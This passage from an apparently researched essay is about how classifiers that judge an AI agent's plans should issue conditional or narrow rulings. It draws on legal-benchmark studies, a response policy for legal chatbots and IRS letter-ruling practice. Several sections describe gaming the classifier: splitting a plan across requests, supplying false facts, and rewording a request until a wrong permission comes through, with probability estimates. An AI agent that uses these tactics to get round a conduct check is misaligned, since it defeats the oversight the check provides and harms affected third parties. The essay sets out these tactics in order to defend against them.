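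PolicyGuardBench's revised test set gives some identical inputs different labels, so any consistent classifier must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, or about 0.5%. The true number of unsupported labels could be higher, because comparing identical inputs detects a missing fact only when the same case appears twice with different labels.

In another part of the audit, a scoring error had the largest effect on the results. A program for marking tax calculations deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. After Xiao and Cai corrected this and a fault in how the program handled zero, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model.

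The audit also tested the effect of wrong intermediate answers by having three models calculate how much property creditors could still reach in 69 bankruptcy cases. Haiku got all 69 right when it worked without intermediate amounts, but only 50 when the prompt supplied the benchmark's original amounts, many of them wrong for this task, as solved steps. The other two models got three or four fewer right. A classifier that rules on issues one at a time and passes each verdict to the next query could spread an error in the same way.

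### What the 41.1% figure measured

A model can also fill a gap without mentioning it. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) report that language models "silently supply assumed values for omitted facts" and that they answer anyway 41.1% of the time, though this figure does not measure silent assumptions. They argue that legal benchmarks use questions that lawyers have tidied up, whereas people without lawyers leave out facts that matter. The concern applies equally to agents.

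Lou and Shin took it from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of requirements that software developers leave out of a prompt, such as that a travel assistant warn about the weather. Yang and colleagues collected 60 such requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They tested how often three models met each requirement when the prompt did not mention it. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the requirement at least 98% of the time.

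The figure therefore counts the times a model did what the developer wanted without being told. The study looked at missing instructions about the output and did not measure how often models invent missing facts about a case.

In the study, models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances. "If a decisive fact is missing, state the condition" is of the second kind, so a developer writing a classifier's prompt should include it explicitly. However, performance fell by as much as 19% as Yang and colleagues added more requirements to the prompt.

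### Noticing a missing condition and answering anyway

Better evidence on silent assumptions comes from questions that lack a necessary fact. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. In 95.5% of cases, DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average by the second step of its written reasoning, but it abstained in only 16.5%. When Fan and colleagues asked it only "What is the value of a?", it reasoned at length and answered 2.

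In May 2026, Gu and colleagues separated failures to notice a gap from failures to act on it. The previous section described their training method, in which a model decides whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. They also tested a plain instruction to check first whether all the necessary information was present. Their figures imply the following split on questions with missing information:

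| Model | Did not notice | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| With the instruction | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| After training | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| With the instruction | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| After training | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Without help, both models often noticed the gap and answered anyway. The instruction alone prevented most of these failures, and training prevented nearly all of them. Failure to notice the gap was harder to fix in Qwen3, which after training still missed it in 27.1% of the questions, almost exactly as often as with the instruction alone.

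On answerable questions, however, the instruction lowered the share of correct answers by 2.7 points for the DeepSeek model and 3.5 for Qwen3, and training lowered it by 5.0 and 4.1. Gu and colleagues used another model to judge whether the written reasoning identified the gap. Fan and colleagues counted any expression of doubt, which partly explains why they reported much higher rates of noticing.

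Neither study gave separate credit for a conditional answer, so neither shows how often a model that answers also states its assumption. *MDCR* comes closer because it scores complete sets of conditions. GPT-4o's F1 on these was 46.8%. A correct list of each page's conditions raised it to 56.1%, information about which conditions the person met raised it to 52.5%, and information about how the conditions were related raised it to 48.5%. All three together raised it only to 57.2%, so GPT-4o also had trouble working out what followed from the conditions.

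The evidence suggests that models need the most help with finding the conditions. An explicit instruction makes a model much more likely to act on a gap it has detected, and a program can keep the verdict consistent with the conditions, but neither can supply a condition the model has missed. If a conduct classifier applies the same rules to many plans, its developers can extract the conditions once, have a person check the list against the rules, and include it in every request.

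## What an agent may do with a narrower ruling, and how it can be misused

Even a correct conditional ruling can lead to a forbidden act if the agent skips a condition or overlooks an issue the classifier left open. Such mistakes are less likely with a clear format and firm rules about which steps the agent can take based on the ruling.

### The response policy of Taranukhin and Shwartz

The closest published format comes from work on legal chatbots. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that evaluators should check whether legal authority supports each claim that could change what a user does. The authority must exist, apply to the user's case on the relevant date, have the status the model gives it and support the claim.

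In the paper's main example, a person who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. A model that says yes can cite a real rule on appeal deadlines, but that rule is for cases between private parties. When a federal agency is a party, the limit is 60 days. If she asked on day 40, the model's answer would lead her to believe wrongly that she was too late.

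Their response policy consists of six acts, and a reply can combine several of them. The last column applies each act to the supplier case:

| Act | When it is appropriate | Supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Authority supports the claim on the facts given | The contract allows the retailer to stop ordering. |
| Narrow | Authority supports only part of what the user asked | The retailer may withhold the invoice only under an order to hold the money. |
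| Ask | A missing fact would change the answer | Has the tax authority issued an order? |
| Warn | A foreseeable mistake could cause serious harm | Withholding without an order breaks the rules. |
| Abstain | Authority supports no useful claim | No verdict on whether a press accusation is an acceptable ground. |
| Correct | The question contains a false premise | The press has accused the supplier, but no court has found against it. |

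A model that abstains under this policy declines to state the unsupported conclusion and continues with the rest of the exchange. For example, if a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days she has to file a claim, the model can decline to state a deadline but still explain how to request a repair and ask where she lives and when she gave notice.

Taranukhin and Shwartz score a reply by comparing its acts with a reference set and then applying fixed penalties. On a high-risk question, a reply that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero. A reply gets limited credit if it refuses everything when a narrower answer was available, or if it asks a useful question but also overclaims.

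They tested their labels on six prompts. For each prompt they wrote three replies by hand: the usual rule without qualification, a broad refusal and a narrowed answer. The 18 replies contained 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. Every reply passed the checks that its sources existed and were on topic, but only seven had an acceptable response policy. These were the six narrowed answers and one unqualified answer, which was right because the opponent in that case was a private company. All six refusals failed, even though none made an unsupported claim.

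The pilot shows that a check on sources alone can miss the difference between a sound narrow answer and an overbroad one. It does not show how often real models fail, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the replies to differ in exactly these ways and no language model took part. They also labelled the replies themselves, without a second, independent set of labels. The pilot did not test whether people or agents act more safely after a narrowed answer.

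### A ruling record

Taranukhin and Shwartz also propose a "warrant card" for each reply, which lists the legal context, the claims, the authority for each claim and how well it supports the claim, the acts used and the risk to the user. The card describes a reply to a question, so it has no entry for an overall verdict on a plan or for facts that the classifier accepted without checking. Tax rulings do include the facts accepted without checking, along with an express statement of what the office did not consider.

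The record below is an invented combination of the two models, and no institution uses it. It follows the version of the supplier case in which an order to hold the money lapses once the supplier pays its tax debt. It also assumes the retailer may rely on the tax authority's notices about whether an order is still in force.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | None. The plan is not cleared. It is forbidden as submitted unless both conditions below hold. |
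| Plan | Stop ordering from the supplier because of press reports that it owes taxes, and withhold payment of its last invoice. |
| Who may rely on it | The retailer and its purchasing agent, for this supplier and this invoice. |
| Facts relied on, unchecked | The contract that the agent submitted is complete and current. The invoice is otherwise due. |
| Issue: contract | Permitted. The contract sets no minimum order. |
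| Issue: press accusation | No verdict. The community's norm is unsettled. |
| Issue: invoice | Permitted if both conditions hold, and otherwise forbidden. |
| Conditions | (a) The tax authority has ordered the retailer to hold the money owed on this invoice. (b) The authority has not told the retailer that the order has ended. |
| Tested, no effect on the invoice | Whether the supplier's last delivery was late. |
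| Not considered | Other contracts with the supplier, and any step not listed in the plan. |

The overall verdict comes first, like the disclaimer in the IRS's 2009 letters. It is also a separate entry, so that a simple program can read it and block the plan.

The agent can use the last two entries to tell whether a newly discovered fact calls for another request. A late delivery would not change the verdict on the invoice, but the classifier did not consider other contracts.

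### What the agent may do next

After it receives the record, the agent should take these steps:

1. Compare the plan and the stated facts with its own records, and submit a corrected request if anything is wrong.
2. Check each condition at its source. For the order, the source is the tax authority's notice, and a colleague's note about the notice is not enough.
3. Match each step of the plan to the issues it depends on. A step is cleared only if all of those issues have favourable verdicts and all of their conditions hold.
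4. Refer each open issue to someone who can settle it.
5. Check the conditions again immediately before acting, and carry out only the cleared steps.
6. Ask for a new ruling if a stated fact changes or the plan gains a step.

If the agent finds an order that covers the invoice and no notice that the order has ended, it may withhold payment, because that step depends only on the invoice issue. If it finds no order, it has to pay. Either way, it may not drop the supplier because of the press reports. The contract permits the retailer to stop ordering, but that step also depends on the unsettled norm.

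The agent must never treat a step as cleared when the ruling on it is blank, unreadable or states no opinion. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault built this rule into ComplianceAgent, which they describe in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026). The program uses a language model to score texts from 0 to 1 for compliance with Canadian and Quebec law, and a text passes only if it scores above 0.80. If the model replies that it has too little information, or the program cannot read the reply, the program treats the text as flagged.

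ComplianceAgent classified all 15 of its test texts correctly, but the violations were blatant. The scoring scale assigns 0.5 to partial compliance, but no text scored between 0.05 and 0.90, so the test provides no evidence about plans that are partly acceptable.

A program that screens texts can safely hold back whatever it has not cleared, but an agent often has no safe default, because doing nothing also has consequences. Some members of the community think nobody should trade with a tax evader, so they may object if the agent keeps ordering from the supplier. When the classifier declines to rule on dropping the supplier, it has not cleared further orders either.

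In that position, the agent should choose the option easiest to reverse and tell the retailer why. It could keep ordering the usual amounts while it waits for an answer on the norm, since it can still stop next month. Halving the orders because of the press reports would raise the same unsettled question as stopping them.

### Who may rely on a ruling

The agent also needs to know whether the ruling will protect it if someone later challenges what it did. Under the IRS's 2026 procedure, a taxpayer can ordinarily rely on its own letter ruling but not on a letter to someone else. Shareholders can rely on their corporation's letter only for directly related items, such as the basis of their stock after a reorganisation. A letter also covers only the transaction it describes, so a similar transaction in the same year needs its own ruling.

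When IRS examiners review the taxpayer's return, they check whether it reflects the letter's conclusions, whether the taxpayer made accurate representations and carried out the transaction substantially as proposed, and whether the law has changed. An examiner who thinks the letter is wrong must refer the matter to the legal office that handles rulings before taking further action.

The consequences depend mainly on who made the mistake:

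| What happened | Effect on the letter ruling |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer misstated or omitted a controlling fact | The IRS revokes or modifies it retroactively |
| The facts at the time of the transaction differed materially from those in the letter | The IRS revokes or modifies it retroactively |
| A controlling fact changed during a continuing series of actions | The IRS revokes or modifies it retroactively |
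| The IRS made an error or changed its view | The IRS can revoke it, but generally not retroactively if the law is unchanged, the letter came before the transaction and the taxpayer relied on it in good faith |
| The taxpayer completed the transaction before the letter arrived | No protection against retroactive revocation |

The taxpayer thus bears the risk that its facts are wrong, while the IRS generally bears the risk of its own legal mistakes. A conduct classifier could divide the risk in the same way. If the purchasing agent submitted an outdated contract, it would lose the protection of the ruling from the start. If the agent submitted the current contract and the classifier misread it, the community would not punish the agent for relying on the ruling.

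However, the tax model doesn't address losses to third parties. When the IRS honours a mistaken letter, the government gives up its own revenue, but if a classifier wrongly permits the retailer to withhold payment of an invoice, the supplier bears the loss, though it had no part in the request. A ruling should therefore protect the agent from penalties but leave the retailer liable for the invoice.

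An agent that withholds payment on Monday and asks for a ruling on Tuesday has not relied on the ruling. For a continuing series of payments, the IRS ordinarily protects those made after it issues a letter ruling and before it revokes it. An agent that acts on the same ruling every month should check each time that the ruling is still in force.

### Partial clearances that readers take for full ones

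The danger of a narrower ruling is that readers remember the permission and forget its limits. Campaigners described the International Court of Justice's opinion as a ruling that nuclear weapons are generally illegal, and election lawyers told clients that a tied vote was almost a win. An agent may make the same mistake when it summarises a ruling for another agent. "The classifier approved the contract point" can become "approved" after two or three summaries.

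A disclaimer is a weak defence. The IRS includes one in its letters, but its published procedures contain no evidence on how many readers heed it. Software can provide a stronger safeguard: a program outside the agent's control that releases a payment or sends a message only if every issue behind that step has a favourable verdict. The program reads the original record, so a badly worded summary makes no difference.

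People can still mislead others about what a ruling covers. A retailer might tell the supplier that a classifier had cleared its decision, when the ruling covered only the contract. The IRS opens the text of its letters to public inspection after removing identifying details. A classifier could similarly give each ruling a reference number and let anyone affected look up the verdicts and open issues. The supplier would then see that the classifier gave no verdict on the press accusation.

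This safeguard depends on someone correctly linking each step to its issues. If the record links "stop ordering" only to the contract, the program will let the agent drop the supplier. The overall verdict is a second check, since it would still show that the whole plan was not cleared.

### Plans split across several requests

A requester can also get harmless-looking rulings by describing each step of a plan separately, as the company in *Court Holding* could have done. Partial rulings make this easier, because a request about one issue no longer looks unusual.

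The IRS has two defences. A request must contain all the facts relating to the transaction, the business reasons for it and copies of the relevant documents. The taxpayer must also disclose whether it or a related party has asked about the same or a similar issue. The disclosure covers earlier rulings, requests that ended without a ruling, requests still pending or submitted at the same time, and preliminary meetings with the office.

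Requiring requesters to disclose similar issues would catch someone who asks the same question repeatedly, but not someone who splits a plan into different questions. "May the retailer stop ordering?" and "May the retailer withhold this invoice?" are not similar issues, so only the duty to describe the whole transaction would reveal that they belong to one plan. If a taxpayer leaves out a controlling fact, the IRS revokes the letter ruling retroactively, so a ruling obtained by hiding a linked step gives little protection once an examiner finds that step.

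Agents may split plans without meaning to. A coordinating agent might assign the contract to one helper and the invoice to another, and each helper would honestly describe everything it knew. A classifier therefore needs to link each request to the retailer and to an identified plan, and to search earlier requests for the same parties, contracts and payments. ComplianceAgent could not do this because it keeps no record of past cases.

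Keeping such records gives the classifier a detailed history of each company's plans, which adds to Hadfield and Weingast's concern that queries force people to disclose private information. The records also work only if the requester cannot easily obtain a new identity. The IRS requires a taxpayer's name for a preliminary meeting, and if no ruling request follows, it may notify the officials who examine the taxpayer's returns. A classifier could adopt a milder version that lets agents explore possible plans freely but rely only on a ruling issued to a named company for a complete plan.

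### False or convenient assumptions

If a classifier accepts facts without checking them, requesters have an incentive to supply facts that produce a favourable verdict. The IRS routinely takes this risk. In *Private Letter Ruling 202611002* (2026), it notes that it verified none of the submitted material and that an audit may require proof. The taxpayer's side had to support its statements with a declaration under penalties of perjury.

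Writing every unchecked fact that affects the verdict into the ruling as a condition removes much of the benefit of lying, because the ruling then applies only if those conditions are true. Suppose the purchasing agent falsely claims to have an order from the tax authority. If the classifier replies "permitted", the agent has a document that looks like a clearance, but it gains nothing from the lie if the reply is "permitted if the tax authority has issued an order". The condition also shows the supplier which fact to dispute.

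The remaining protection comes from later checks, which have to be frequent enough, or carry a large enough penalty, to deter lying. If audits catch one false statement in twenty, a dishonest requester gains on average unless the penalty is more than twenty times what the lie earns. Prosecution does not deter a software agent, so the penalty has to fall on the company that uses it. Audits cannot undo some acts, such as deleting records or releasing private data. For those, the classifier should verify the decisive facts itself or decline to rule.

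Requesters can also improve their chances without lying outright, by rewording the request until it passes. ComplianceAgent automates a form of this by having a language model rewrite a failed text up to three times. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault have not yet tested whether the rewriting preserves the meaning. Rewriting can be useful for a policy document, because the text itself has to comply. But when the text describes a plan, a rewrite may change the description without changing the plan.

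Suppose a classifier wrongly permits a forbidden plan 5% of the time, and its errors on different wordings are independent. A requester who submits the original and three rewrites has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong permission. With twenty versions, the chance is 64%. In practice the errors would be related, so the increase would be smaller. The classifier can limit this risk by comparing each new request with earlier ones to identify what has changed in the plan.

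### A shared line for the community to enforce

Narrower rulings may help the agent that receives them but weaken the community's rules. Hadfield and Weingast require an institution's labels to be clear, free of contradiction and unique, because the people who punish a breach have to agree on what counts as one. Many "permitted if" or "no opinion" rulings may leave each member to decide that alone.

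Their two-buyer example shows how much doubt the arrangement can tolerate. With the figures used earlier, the seller saves 55 by cheating one buyer and loses 40.5 for each buyer who boycotts. Suppose a ruling makes the label depend on a condition, and each buyer independently concludes with probability q that the seller's conduct was a breach. If they act on those conclusions, the seller's expected loss is 81q, which deters cheating only if q is above about 68%. Even at 80%, a buyer who boycotts will be alone one time in five. The true threshold is higher, because each buyer also has to predict what the other buyer and the seller expect. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that a legal order can tolerate much less doubt than any one member could.

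A condition creates such doubt when only the requester can see whether it is met. The ruling "Withholding is a breach unless the tax authority has published an order" avoids this problem, because it gives a single answer in every case and everyone can look up whether an order has been published. If enforcement depends on other members of the community, the classifier should use publicly observable conditions where the rules allow it.

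The institution can also separate advice to one requester from rules for everyone. IRS staff may not use unpublished rulings as precedents in other cases. The agency publishes revenue rulings as general guidance. These apply the law to stated facts and can serve as precedents in new cases with substantially the same facts. Its policy is to publish every substantive ruling needed to apply tax law uniformly. A classifier could similarly give narrow answers to individual agents and, when many requests leave the same issue open, refer it to the institution to settle with a public rule.

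Until the institution does so, the community needs a default. Before it acts, the purchasing agent should treat the norm on press accusations as uncleared. Other members could treat the same conduct as not punishable. Each default gives a definite answer to whoever needs it, although under the second nobody is deterred in the meantime. The objection is therefore strongest for norms that stay unsettled for years.

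It is a weaker argument for declining whole cases. Hadfield and Weingast accept that no institution can publish labels in advance for every situation. If the classifier refuses to rule on the supplier's case at all, the community gets no label for the press accusation and also loses the clear labels for the contract and the invoice.

### When outright abstention is the better answer

Sometimes the classifier has nothing useful to separate out. If the whole plan depends on one unsettled norm, a favourable verdict on a minor point adds little and may look like encouragement. A conditional ruling also adds little if every available condition repeats the question, or if the description has so many gaps that the classifier cannot list them.

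A narrow ruling can do harm even when it is correct. Suppose an agent asks which of several ways to divide a payment would avoid a reporting rule. A ruling on each version would show it how to evade the rule. If the plan appears to have a forbidden purpose, the classifier should decline the whole request, because issue-by-issue rulings would help the agent remove the steps that reveal that purpose.

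The risk of misreading matters most when the possible harm is severe. Suppose agents mistake 2% of partial rulings for full clearances, and each partial ruling they read correctly yields 1 unit of benefit. Issuing partial rulings is then worthwhile on average only if a misreading does less than 49 units of harm, because 0.98 × 1 has to exceed 0.02 times the harm. The harm is probably below that limit for a late invoice, but not for a step that could endanger lives, unless a separate program reliably blocks uncleared steps.

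Finally, someone else may already be deciding the question. The IRS ordinarily does not issue a letter ruling if the identical issue in one of the taxpayer's earlier returns is under examination or in litigation. If a human jury is considering whether press accusations are an acceptable ground in this supplier's case, a classifier's verdict on a closely related issue could conflict with the jury's.

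A classifier that abstains can still give its reason and general information. The IRS sometimes sends an information letter instead of a ruling, describing well-established principles of tax law without applying them to the taxpayer's transaction. The purchasing agent could likewise receive the general rule on orders to hold money, marked as information that it may not rely on as a ruling.
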